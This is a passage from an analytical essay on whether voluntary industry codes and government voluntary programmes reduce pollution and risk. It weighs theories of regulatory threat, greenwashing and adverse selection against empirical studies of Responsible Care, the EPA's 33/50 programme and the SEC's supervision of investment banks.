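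The evidence fits the threat explanation, but also others. A state with many environmentalists has more people who might lobby for a law, and more customers, employees and neighbours who might object to a polluter directly. Education is also a doubtful instrument, because well-educated states may attract cleaner factories.

Two stock-market studies that Maxwell and colleagues cite are ambiguous in the same way. In 1989 the federal government published its first inventory of companies' toxic releases. One study found that the stock value of the companies listed fell by $4.1 million on the day the figures came out. The other found that the companies with the largest falls later cut their releases more than their competitors did. Investors may have expected new regulation, or lawsuits and angry customers.

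The EPA announced the 33/50 programme in 1991. From then to 1994, releases of the programme's chemicals fell by 42 per cent, while releases of the other chemicals in the inventory fell by 22 per cent. Perhaps firms took the programme as a sign that federal rules would follow. But the EPA chose the programme's chemicals, and their releases may already have been changing at a different rate.

### When nobody can enforce the agreement

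Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms can't reverse a voluntary cut. That is reasonable when a firm makes the cut by installing a new furnace, but not when it makes a non-binding promise about future conduct. Glachant's *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (2004) studies what happens when the only punishment for breaking an agreement is the law that the agreement was meant to replace, and the firm can lobby to weaken that law.

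Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ideal cut is 100 units. By spending £1 million on campaign contributions, the firm could persuade the legislature to require only 50, which would cost it another £1 million. The firm would therefore prefer any voluntary cut that costs less than £2 million. If costs rise with the square of the cut, it would accept up to about 71 units, more than the law would require. Glachant finds that when someone can enforce the agreement, such a deal always exists and is always better than the law, although it never reaches the ideal.

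Without enforcement, a firm compares the cost of keeping its promise now with the cost of the law later. A patient firm that values a future pound at 80p will keep a promise that costs up to £1.6 million, or about 63 units. For a firm that values it at 40p, the limit is £800,000, or about 45 units, and the regulator would have done better to legislate at the start.

In the model, both firms will sign whatever the regulator puts in front of them, even a promise to cut 100 units. If they break it, the worst they face is the law they would have faced anyway, only later. The regulator therefore can't tell from a signature whether a firm intends to comply. It also doesn't know how patient the firm is, so it has to choose between a modest target that even an impatient firm would meet and a stricter one that some firms would break.

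In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target, and the European Union adopted binding limits in 2009, eleven years after the promise. The carmakers may have made the promise to gain time, or they may have tried and failed, and an outsider would have found it hard to tell which before the deadline.

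Lobbying affects an unenforceable agreement in two opposite ways. If industry strongly influences legislators, the law will be weak, and an agreement compares well with it. But a weak law is also a weak punishment for breaking the agreement, so firms will keep only weak promises. In his later article, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, Glachant concludes that agreements can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. In that case, though, doing better than legislation is a low bar, because lobbying has weakened the law.

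Firms can also improve their conduct unilaterally before negotiations start, to pre-empt future policy. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* models this case and finds that society gains if the regulator can respond only with mandatory rules, but loses if the regulator then chooses a voluntary agreement.

### How strong the threat has to be

Several scholars, including Coglianese and Nash, have argued that voluntary approaches are most likely to work when accompanied by a strong regulatory threat. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reviews this literature and points out that threats create problems, such as free riding, that rewards from customers or governments do not. Customers can pay a premium to a clean firm and not to its dirty competitor, but both firms benefit if a threatened law never passes.

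Bryden (2012), reviewing research on voluntary agreements, also found that some of the most effective were the least voluntary, with substantial disincentives for staying out and sanctions for failing to comply. This supports the case only indirectly, because a sanction written into an agreement differs from a threat of future law.

The threat behind a government's own programme may also be weaker than it looks. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may turn to voluntary programmes because political opposition has made a tax impossible. Firms that know this will put a low value on *p* from the start. Lyon and Maxwell (2007), in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, note growing evidence that such programmes often have little effect on their participants. The threat explanation predicts this result for a programme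 with no threat behind it, but so does the view that firms join for the sake of appearances. The weak results of most of the 161 schemes in the RSPB's review also fit both views, so failures alone can't decide between them. More useful evidence would come from firms whose expectations of a law rose or fell while everything else stayed the same.

The strongest challenge to the usual view came from Lyon and Maxwell (2004), two economists who accept that threats matter. In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, they found that a more likely law doesn't always produce more voluntary action. In their model, an environmental group decides whether to campaign for a law, and the industry can try to prevent the campaign by acting voluntarily first.

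The table applies their formulas to an invented case in which the law would cost the industry 100 and a campaign would cost the group a tenth of what it would gain from the law. If a campaign has a 15 per cent chance of success, the industry can deter the group from campaigning by making a third of the cut that the law would require. The group could then gain only the remaining two thirds, and a 15 per cent chance of that is worth no more than the campaign costs.

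| Chance that a proposed law passes | Share of the law's cut needed to keep the group out | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | 0 | 0 | Nothing, since the group won't campaign |
| 15% | 33% | 11 | 15 | Volunteers a third of the cut |
| 50% | 80% | 64 | 50 | Nothing, and takes its chances |
| 90% | 89% | 79 | 90 | Volunteers most of the cut |

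The industry volunteers when the law is fairly unlikely, stops when it is about as likely as not, and starts again when it is nearly certain. When the chance of the law passing is 15 per cent, pre-empting it is worthwhile because doing so costs little. At 90 per cent, pre-empting it costs a lot, but the law would cost even more. In between, the industry would have to do nearly as much as the law requires to avoid a law that may never pass.

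Segerson and Miceli reach a different result because the firm in their model bargains with a regulator that can promise to drop the law in return for a modest cut. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, nobody can make that promise. The industry gains nothing from a voluntary cut that is slightly too small to keep the group out, so it either cuts enough to do that or makes no cut. Which model fits depends on who controls the threat. Segerson and Miceli's fits better when a minister can withdraw the bill, and Lyon and Maxwell's fits better when the threat comes from scattered campaigners and legislators.

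Uncertainty about the group's campaign costs can also raise or lower the voluntary cut. Lyon and Maxwell simulated an industry that didn't know these costs. The law would require a cut of 0.5 and had a 90 per cent chance of passing once proposed. When campaigns were expensive on average, more uncertainty raised the voluntary cut from 0.32 to 0.37, because the industry wanted to guard against an unusually capable opponent. When campaigns were cheap on average, more uncertainty lowered the cut from 0.45 to 0.39, because deterring the most capable opponent was too expensive and the industry settled for deterring the weakest.

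Lyon and Maxwell stress that the threat of regulation still drives these results. They object only to the idea that the threat must be strong and credible before firms will act. They also suggest that voluntary action may come in two bursts as an issue matures, first when a law is a distant possibility and again when it is close, with a quiet period between them. If so, a researcher who looked only at the quiet period could wrongly conclude that threats don't work.

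The model was developed with climate policy in mind. Twenty-eight large companies had formed the Chicago Climate Exchange by 2004 and promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 4 per cent by 2006, compared with their 1998–2001 levels, even though the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. The model predicts a small, early cut like this when a law is unlikely but possible. But a company might also make such a cut to please its customers, or to learn how emissions trading works before it has to.

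## The case that voluntary codes mostly produce appearances

Under both explanations so far, firms benefit only if they do something real. A brand attracts customers only while members behave better than other firms, and a voluntary cut prevents a law only if it satisfies the people who want the law. Sceptics reply that customers and legislators usually can't see what a firm has done. If a logo or an annual report satisfies them, a firm can benefit while avoiding most of the expense of complying.

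### Who joins

A dirty chemical company has more to gain than a clean one from joining a code. Campaigners, inspectors and lawyers are more likely to pursue it, and King and Lenox describe membership as a form of insurance against them. After an accident, the company can tell a court that it was following commonly accepted practice and so was not negligent. If the code's sponsor can't keep such companies out, they will be more likely to join than clean ones, a problem known as adverse selection.

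King and Lenox studied about 1,500 American chemical firms. They weighted each plant's toxic releases, as listed in the federal inventory, by how dangerous each chemical was, then compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of that size in the same line of business. In 1990, when 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care, members' plants tended to release more than expected. Members were also larger and better known than other firms, and were more often in the dirtier branches of the industry.

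This pattern arose partly because the programme's members in 1990 were the trade association's members, many of whom had presumably joined for its lobbying. Later changes in membership are a better test of whom the code attracted, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully. The study therefore shows that the code failed to screen out poor performers, but it is weaker evidence that the code attracted them.

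Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes for adverse selection in 2003. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), Lenox draws on that work and the Responsible Care studies to conclude that a programme without explicit penalties is likely to attract poor performers and then give them a reason to slacken, because membership already gives them the insurance. Lenox calls firms that join and do little "laggards". In Responsible Care, they tended to be dirtier firms from dirtier branches of the industry, while the firms that stayed out and did nothing tended to be small or to make few chemicals.

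### The smoke screen

Without a shared code, companies respond to public pressure in different ways. One might publish pollution figures for each plant, another might hire an outside inspector, and a third might print a brochure. An insurer or a campaigner can learn something from those differences. The differences are harder to see once every company declares that it follows the same code, and King and Lenox call the result a "smoke screen".

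Suppose that 30 firms in an industry of 100 take pollution seriously and publish detailed figures that let outsiders identify them. Then 90 firms, including those 30, adopt a code and replace their own reports with its logo. An outsider now knows only that a member has a one-in-three chance of being serious. The 30 serious firms no longer stand out, so they have less reason to keep spending money on pollution control.

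Club theory predicts the opposite, that a brand gives outsiders information they lacked. Which outcome occurs depends on whether the brand reveals more or less than good firms would have revealed on their own.

A voluntary code can hide poor performance only while outsiders have no other way to judge a firm. US law required chemical plants to report their releases, which allowed King and Lenox to find that members cut releases no faster than non-members. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

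### Symbolic adoption

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because other people expect them to. A company without a safety department or a planning process looks irresponsible, so it sets one up. If the new structure would interfere with the company's ordinary work, managers keep the two separate, which sociologists call decoupling.

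James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that many large American companies in the 1970s and 1980s announced plans that would tie their chief executive's pay to long-term results, and that a good number then made little or no use of them. Shareholders tended to welcome the announcement whether or not the company followed through.

A company can also carry out its policy faithfully and still achieve little, because the policy is only loosely connected to its purpose. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell highlighted this kind of decoupling in 2012, and it is a particular risk with goal-based standards. King and Lenox point out that a chemical company could meet Responsible Care's requirement for ongoing reduction of waste with a programme to use less paper in its offices, even if its plants kept releasing as much as before.

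King and Lenox suggest that the chemical industry was especially prone to this because it had set out to protect its reputation. If a fishing community lets its members overfish, they go hungry. Pollution, by contrast, hurt chemical companies mainly by damaging their reputation, so their association could help them by changing what people thought of the industry.

### Buying time

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms pre-empt a law by cutting pollution. Sceptics think firms can hold off a law for at least a few years just by announcing a code, because legislators need time to find out whether it works. Givel (2007), in *Motivation of chemical industry social responsibility through Responsible Care*, interprets the chemical industry's internal documents this way.

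Some of the evidence that firms adopt voluntary codes to avoid or delay regulation is public. Lenox notes that the chemical association itself listed avoiding costly government intervention among its reasons for creating Responsible Care. In 1993 two consultants advised companies that voluntary action on greenhouse gases "may delay regulatory action". These statements show what firms hoped for, but not that a law would otherwise have passed. A company that hopes to delay a law may also be cutting its emissions, and checking this requires comparing what it reports with what it does.

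### The greenhouse gas registry

Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon made that comparison for American electricity companies. A 1992 law created a public registry where companies could report reductions in their greenhouse gas emissions to the Department of Energy. To encourage companies to take part, the department kept the rules loose. According to the University of Michigan press release *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a company could report on the whole firm or only on projects of its choice. It could measure its reductions against any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or an estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted.

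Suppose a company's emissions rise from 10 million tonnes to 11 million because it opens a new coal plant, while improvements to an old plant save 300,000 tonnes. Under the rules, the company can report the old plant as a project and leave out the new one. Or it can estimate that it would have emitted 11.5 million tonnes without its efforts, and report a reduction of 500,000.

Kim and Lyon could check the reports because electricity companies also had to tell a federal regulator how much fuel they burned. A company officer certified those figures and risked penalties if they were wrong. Power plants had no practical technology for capturing carbon at the time, so the carbon in the fuel gave a good estimate of their carbon dioxide emissions. Of the 550 voluntary reports they examined, 323, or 59 per cent, came from companies whose emissions had risen.

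*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) found that participants in a voluntary emissions registry, as a group, reported reductions while their emissions rose. Emissions fell among companies that didn't take part. This doesn't show that joining the registry raised emissions, because participants tended to be large companies facing growing demand, while non-participants were more often shrinking. Participation made no significant difference to carbon intensity, meaning emissions relative to output.

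In a later paper, *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, Kim and Lyon (2014) studied 54 participating companies from 1995 to 2003 and found that many had understated their reductions. The median report overstated them by only 5.5 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier count, because a company that reports a cut while its emissions rise has overstated by more than 100 per cent. The later paper used fewer observations and counted only reductions at sources the companies owned, which may explain some of the difference. The size of the typical exaggeration remains uncertain.

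Growing companies, which need regulators' goodwill to get permits to expand, tended to overstate. Companies in states that had opened their electricity markets to competition tended to understate, especially when profits were low. Kim and Lyon argue that these companies had more to fear from shareholders who regarded environmental spending as waste. If so, companies adjusted their reports to suit whichever audience mattered most. Both kinds of error were smaller where environmental groups had more members.

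The registry is easy for sceptics to criticise, since it asked companies for reports but set no goal for their emissions. It still shows how much a firm can gain from choosing its own measure. Lyon blamed the rules and said companies weren't lying. The Department of Energy tightened the rules in 2006 by requiring company-wide figures, but suspended the programme in 2011 after budget cuts. The department's *Rescinding Reporting Requirements, Certification, Independent Verification, and DOE Review* (2025) proposed to stop requiring companies to certify their reports, to stop encouraging outside verification, and to end the department's own review.

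Voluntary figures are still unreliable elsewhere. A Harvard study by Cohen and Rouen found that a large majority of S&P 500 companies later revised the annual emissions they had disclosed, and that more than 135 million tons had gone unreported. Some of those revisions were presumably honest corrections, but anyone who relied on the first figures was still misled.

### The investment banks

Sceptics' best-known financial case is the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran from 2004 to 2008. American law gave the SEC power over the brokerage firms inside the big investment banks, but no agency had power over the groups as a whole. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, explained in a May 2008 speech that the law did not require these groups to calculate their capital or maintain liquidity across the whole business.

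The five largest investment banks, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, volunteered for supervision by the SEC. They agreed to let it examine each bank's whole corporate group, to report to it regularly, to keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a period without new borrowing, and to measure their capital by the international standard for banks. Under that standard, they had to maintain capital of at least 10 per cent of their risk-adjusted assets.

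In return, their brokerage firms could use the banks' own risk models to calculate how much capital to hold. The programme also spared their European operations from supervision by the European Union, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*.

In March 2008 Bear Stearns ran out of cash within days, and JPMorgan Chase bought it in a forced sale. That September the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, reported in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) that Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements, which raised doubts about whether they were adequate. SEC staff had also known that the bank was borrowing heavily and had concentrated its business in mortgage securities. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC faults itself in Bear debacle*, Kotz wrote that they saw "numerous,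 potential red flags" and took no action to limit the risks. They had asked whether the bank was thinking of raising more capital but didn't press it to do so.

Cox ended the programme on 26 September, when it had no independent investment banks left to supervise. Lehman had gone bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. In an SEC statement, Cox said it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw whenever they liked weakened the SEC's mandate, and that the inspector general's main findings all followed from the SEC's lack of legal authority.

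Cox had an interest in blaming a lack of authority, because the inspector general had just criticised the agency he led. Lack of authority explains why the SEC couldn't order Bear Stearns to raise capital, but not why staff who saw the danger didn't press the bank to act. Banks also had a reason not to withdraw, since they would have had to find another way to satisfy the European authorities.

### What defenders reply

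Defenders of voluntary supervision can add that the banks failed for other reasons. Washington Mutual in the United States and Northern Rock in Britain had compulsory supervisors and collapsed in the same crisis. Since Bear Stearns met the programme's requirements, a law with the same requirements would have allowed the same balance sheet. This is a good answer to Cox's claim that the trouble lay in the programme being voluntary, but it does little to answer the sceptics' point that firms can satisfy a standard on paper without becoming safer, as Bear Stearns did.

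Another reply is that organisations that adopt a policy for show can later put it into practice. Kim and Lyon cite several studies in which this happened. In one, András Tilcsik followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal method for setting budgets and largely ignored it. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people trained in the method. They believed in it, and as their numbers grew they began to use it. A company that hires an environmental manager to fill in a code's forms could change in the same way, though the company, unlike the agency, has competitors that could undercut it while it changes.

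Responsible Care may have changed too. King and Lenox noted in 2000 that industry leaders had admitted that its results were disappointing, and that the programme was moving towards outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, one of the two later reported that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. The same article credits the programme with raising chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears about chemical production, though either better conduct or a successful smoke screen could have calmed those fears.

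The last reply comes from Kidd (2022), who argues in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections* that markets, government regulation and self-regulation are all imperfect, so a code's flaws don't show that an alternative would do better. Industry members know more about their business than a government does, even if they know less than they need to. And where no law exists, a code that achieves a little may still be better than no rule at all.

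That was roughly the choice the SEC faced in 2004, when Congress had given it no power over the banks' parent companies. But the banks had volunteered partly to avoid European supervision, so without the programme they might have faced a different supervisor rather than none. The same difficulty arises wherever firms adopt a code to delay a law. If the delay succeeds, the code looks better than the absence of a law, which it helped to cause.

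## Do members of environmental programmes improve more than they would have anyway?

The three explanations predict different results for firms that join a scheme. If codes can govern firms, members should improve more than similar firms outside. If firms improve because of the threat of law, all firms facing that threat should improve, and membership should add little, except where a few firms make the improvements on behalf of the rest. If codes mostly help firms look good, members should do no better than outsiders, and perhaps worse, because membership shields them from criticism.

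American environmental programmes offer the best test because a separate law holds members and non-members to the same reporting rules, so researchers can compare the two. Since 1987, factories with ten or more employees that handle more than a set amount of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their releases every year. Factories report their own figures, so the data contain errors, but a firm can't choose its own baseline or leave out its worst plant, as companies could in the greenhouse gas registry.

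### Responsible Care and pollution

Responsible Care, which the chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster, is close to a pure test of a code without penalties. Members graded themselves in a yearly report that their chief executive signed, and none had ever been expelled for falling short. King and Lenox note that the trade association had limited ability to penalise members, because competition law often restricts how far rivals can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement.

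One study followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. After allowing for differences such as size and line of business, it found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The study also compared firms with themselves before and after joining or leaving, which removes any fixed difference between firms. This comparison also suggested that firms improved more slowly as members, but the result was not statistically significant. Few firms joined or left in those years, so the comparison was based on limited data.

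Across the whole industry, emissions weighted by toxicity fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after 1990. But only non-members sped up, while members improved no faster than they had before the code. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have done more to improve non-members than members, perhaps by drawing campaigners' attention to the firms that hadn't joined. If so, comparing the two groups understates what the code achieved.

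In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 1,523 firms that owned 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. They measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, because plants don't publish their output. In the raw figures, this measure fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants from 1990 to 2000, and by 2.6 per cent a year at other plants.

But members' plants also released about three times as much pollution per employee on average. Suppose that any plant releasing 300 units per employee tends to cut its releases by 12 per cent a year, because it has easy savings to make or new rules to meet, and any plant releasing 100 units tends to cut by 3 per cent. If most members are at 300 and most outsiders at 100, members will appear to be improving four times as fast even if the code has no effect. A fair comparison would match members with outsiders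 that release similar amounts per employee.

The study's results change as the comparison gets stricter:

| What is compared | Result for members |
|---|---|
| Average pollution per employee over time | Fell by 11.8% a year, against 2.6% for others |
| Plants with similar size, industry, neighbourhood and pollution the year before | More than 20% higher pollution per employee |
| The same, corrected for firms' choice to join | 3–5% higher, which could be chance |

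The last step relies on instrumental variables, including the circumstances of a firm's other plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code becomes cheaper for the whole company. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed, so a change in that plant's pollution is more likely to have been caused by the code.

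Without this correction, members look considerably worse than similar outsiders, but the correction removes most of the code's apparent harm. That suggests adverse selection, with firms that found pollution hard to cut being keener to join. The correction does not restore the benefit that the raw figures seemed to show. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 2 per cent reduction in pollution to a 12 per cent increase, at a time when pollution per employee was falling by about 6 per cent a year across all plants. The model takes the previous year's pollution as given, so these are effects within a single year, and even a small one could build up over a decade.

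Some versions of the analysis found that membership raised pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent. These increases were significant only at the 10 per cent level, and only in some periods, so they are weak evidence of harm. But with a larger sample of 3,278 plants, the pair later estimated the increase at 15.1 per cent. They can't say why membership would increase pollution, but regulators may have relaxed their scrutiny of members, or managers may have treated membership as a substitute for cutting pollution.

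An average near zero could include some firms that improved while others free-rode, as Dawson and Segerson's model predicts. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such a group of improving firms but didn't find one. Counting each member plant in each year as one case, they estimated a significant reduction in pollution in about 1 per cent of cases and a significant increase in about a third. Large firms did no better than small ones. The dirtiest plants did somewhat better, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members.

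The number of employees is an imperfect measure of output, because a plant that automates will pollute more per worker even if its output and emissions stay the same. The pair got similar results with other measures. They also tested only one of the code's six subjects, and managers who joined because of Bhopal may have cared more about preventing a major accident than about reducing routine releases.

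### Responsible Care and accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran tested that possibility in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 1,867 firms with 2,963 plants over the same years and concluded that membership made accidents much less likely.

The raw accident figures look bad for the code. In slides on their paper *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give a yearly rate of 1.59 accidents per 100 members' plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants, counting only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. But members' plants were larger and more hazardous. To correct for firms choosing whether to join, they used the share of a firm's toxic releases that clean air law already required it to cut. A firm with a high share could join cheaply because it had to make many of the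 cuts anyway. The equipment used to make those cuts, which burns off fumes before they reach the chimney, shouldn't affect whether a worker falls or a vessel bursts.

These are their estimates for members' plants:

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Without the code | With the code | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 (69%) |
| Accidents involving process safety or breaches related to the code | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 (86%) |

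The estimates in the table's top and bottom rows can't both be right. They imply that without the code, the accidents in the bottom row would have outnumbered those in the top row, even though the top row includes them. The two estimates come from separate models, and serious accidents are so rare (304 in nearly 24,000 plant-years) that each model is imprecise. Both estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the estimate for fatal accidents isn't significant.

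A simpler method, which compared members' plants with similar non-member plants, found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, equal to nearly 30 per cent of members' actual rate. Despite the limits of matching, this estimate is probably more reliable than the 69 per cent one. Even the smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

The reason a code might prevent accidents but not pollution may be that an accident hurts the firm that has it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use a figure of $26 million for the property damage alone, and a firm with fewer accidents also faces lower insurance costs and fewer claims. Many of the toxic releases, by contrast, were legal and cost the firm little, and the people who breathed them lived outside the plant.

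Improving safety also tends to cost less than cutting emissions. A plant can often become safer if senior managers focus on safety, and Responsible Care was good at getting their attention. Chief executives had to sign a safety report and then face their peers at regional meetings, and plants had to audit themselves. Workers also have a strong reason to cooperate, since they are the ones who get hurt. Management attention alone is usually not enough to cut emissions, because that tends to require buying new equipment or redesigning a process.

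This result fits only one part of the sociologists' account of codes, that firms imitate good practice when it also saves them money. It is harder to reconcile with the strongest form of scepticism, since a code that produced only appearances wouldn't have prevented any accidents. It also gives advocates little support, because they need codes to work when good conduct costs the firm more than it saves, and this one apparently didn't on pollution.

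The industry's reputation improved in any case. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the code began. Investors and the public may have noticed that plants were becoming safer, or the code may simply have reassured them. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found that outside certification, which became compulsory in 2005, had no significant further effect on accidents.

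### The 33/50 programme

Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 programme had a numerical goal and was run by a regulator. The agency wrote to the 509 largest emitters of the programme's 17 chemicals in early 1991 and eventually invited 10,167 firms. Only 1,294 accepted, but they accounted for 59 per cent of the releases in 1990. More than four in five of these participants promised a specific cut.

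From 1990 to 1996 members' releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59 per cent and non-members' by 43 per cent. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) tried to estimate how much of the members' reduction was due to membership. They followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995, modelled each firm's decision to join, and used that model to correct for self-selection. They concluded that by 1995 membership had reduced releases by more than 45 per cent of members' 1990 level. Khanna and Damon had earlier estimated the effect at below 19 per cent.

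An effect of 45 per cent is hard to believe. Members in this sample cut their releases by an average of 50 per cent between 1991 and 1995, and non-members by 34 per cent. The figures aren't exactly comparable, but if membership accounted for 45 points of the members' cut, they would have hardly improved without it, while non-members cut by a third. The timing is also odd, because between 70 and 85 per cent of the effect came in 1992, when a firm that joined in late 1991 had had little time to redesign a factory. Cuts already under way before firms joined would produce the same pattern.

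Innes and Sam partly answer the criticism that members were claiming credit for reductions they had already made. Between 1988 and 1990, before the programme existed, members cut their releases by 18.5 per cent, less than the 35.5 per cent cut by non-members.

The findings on motives are more useful for choosing between the explanations. A firm that had recently faced enforcement action was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Although the EPA was officially neutral, by 1995 membership had lowered a plant's chance of inspection by 26 per cent and of enforcement action by 44 per cent. Firms in states with more Sierra Club members were also more likely to join, and they released less. Selling directly to consumers made no significant difference to joining or to releases. So firms seem to have joined to please regulators and forestall campaigners, while customers, who are central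 to club theory, had no visible influence.

Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, reached the opposite conclusion about pollution. They studied invited firms from 19 industry groups and attributed the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 to a trend unrelated to the programme.

Such a trend is plausible. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) explains that an international treaty was already phasing out two of the programme's 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. Releases of those two fell by 86 per cent during the programme, and releases of the other 15 fell by 40 per cent. A 1990 law had also classed the programme's chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, so firms could expect binding limits within about a decade. The first public figures on toxic releases, in 1989, had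 embarrassed many companies into acting before the EPA wrote to them. The expected limits fit the threat explanation, because they gave members and non-members the same reason to cut releases.

In a 2006 study that excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals, Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme's effects varied by industry. In the chemical and metal industries, members' emissions rose relative to those of similar non-members. Gamper-Rabindran also suggested that some firms may have reduced their reported releases by recycling more waste rather than producing less of it, which was the programme's aim.

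Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a member. The EPA counted a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. Bi and Khanna found that member companies owned 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 had made their own commitment. They compared those plants with the 12,463 other eligible plants and calculated that releases fell 35 per cent faster each year at the committed plants. The effect was significant only for plants that joined in 1991, and later joiners did no better than plants that never joined. Their paper was a preliminary draft, but *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption*, a later study of the programme, also found that participants did better. They were 38 per cent more likely than others to adopt practices that prevent pollution.

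Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the programme. They compared the plants that had made their own commitment with sister plants that hadn't, and found that a commitment made no difference to releases.

Both results could be right. If a company promised a cut and then made it wherever that was cheapest, its uncommitted plants would improve along with the committed ones, and a comparison between sister plants would show no difference. Vidovic and Khanna chose this design to isolate plants that had no reward of their own for taking part. Their results suggest that a plant will not do more without an incentive, but are weaker evidence about whether the company as a whole kept its promise.

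### ISO 14001 and Performance Track

Plants that adopt ISO 14001 must pay an outside auditor to certify their environmental management system, but they don't have to publish the findings or meet a particular emissions level. Potoski and Prakash called this arrangement a "weak sword" in 2005, but found that among more than 3,000 American plants with large air emissions, certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. The result held after they allowed for each plant's past emissions, compliance record and choice to join. The last of these adjustments is the weakest, since a plant willing to pay an auditor may already have decided to clean up.

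By contrast, Barla's 2007 study of the standard at pulp and paper mills in Quebec found no such general improvement. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compare its results with their own on Responsible Care. The study covers only one industry in one province, but it does show that certification doesn't reliably make every plant cleaner.

Performance Track, which the EPA ran from 2000 to 2009, tried to avoid adverse selection by admitting only plants with good records. In return, according to Innes and Sam, members got less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. Coglianese and Nash studied the programme for years and found that members' environmental performance wasn't demonstrably better than that of comparable plants outside it. Members differed from other plants in that they liked dealing with government agencies and community groups.

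We can't reliably quantify the programme's effect, because members chose their own goals from a menu, such as saving water or cutting waste, and the EPA had no equivalent figures for non-members. Coglianese and Nash's work is better evidence about who joined than about how joining affected them. Still, if a regulator that checks applicants' records can't reliably identify the best performers, a customer is unlikely to identify them from a logo.

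### The average effect

The economists Morgenstern and Pizer compared seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan in Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* The effects ranged from zero to 28 per cent, and 33/50 had by far the largest. The six programmes on energy and climate achieved less than 10 per cent, and typically about 5 per cent.

Climate Wise, an EPA programme in which firms chose energy-saving measures from a checklist, was at the bottom of that range. It had little or no effect on members' fuel use and slightly increased their electricity use, and after two years no effect was detectable. German cement makers met a voluntary target by improving their fuel efficiency at about the same rate as in the previous two decades. Denmark got better results by adding a financial incentive to its agreements. Energy-intensive firms got back almost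 all of a green tax if they carried out an energy audit and made the worthwhile improvements it identified, and had to repay the rebate if they didn't. Analysts estimated savings of 2 to 8 per cent.

Morgenstern and Pizer noticed that strong incentives increased membership much more than the effect on each member. Schemes with strong incentives therefore achieved more in total, mainly because more firms took part.

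Pooled evidence is no more encouraging. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that Darnall and Sides combined nine studies published between 1999 and 2007 and found members' performance disappointing. Darnall partly blamed weak goals, and noted that a company outside a programme may have set itself harder ones. The pooled result has the same selection problems as the studies it combines, so it can't establish what effect membership had.

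Joining a voluntary environmental programme probably reduces a typical member's pollution by about 5 per cent at most, and possibly not at all. The best guess is that Responsible Care had no effect or made pollution slightly worse before it introduced outside certification. The 33/50 programme may have done much more, but credible estimates from much the same data range from zero to 45 per cent. Most of this evidence comes from programmes that began in the 1990s or earlier. It covers pollution much better than safety, where the one careful study of accidents found more favourable results.

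These results count against the view that codes can govern firms by themselves, at least where compliance is expensive. They are less helpful for choosing between the other two explanations, because both imply that membership will add little and they differ mainly on why non-members also improved.

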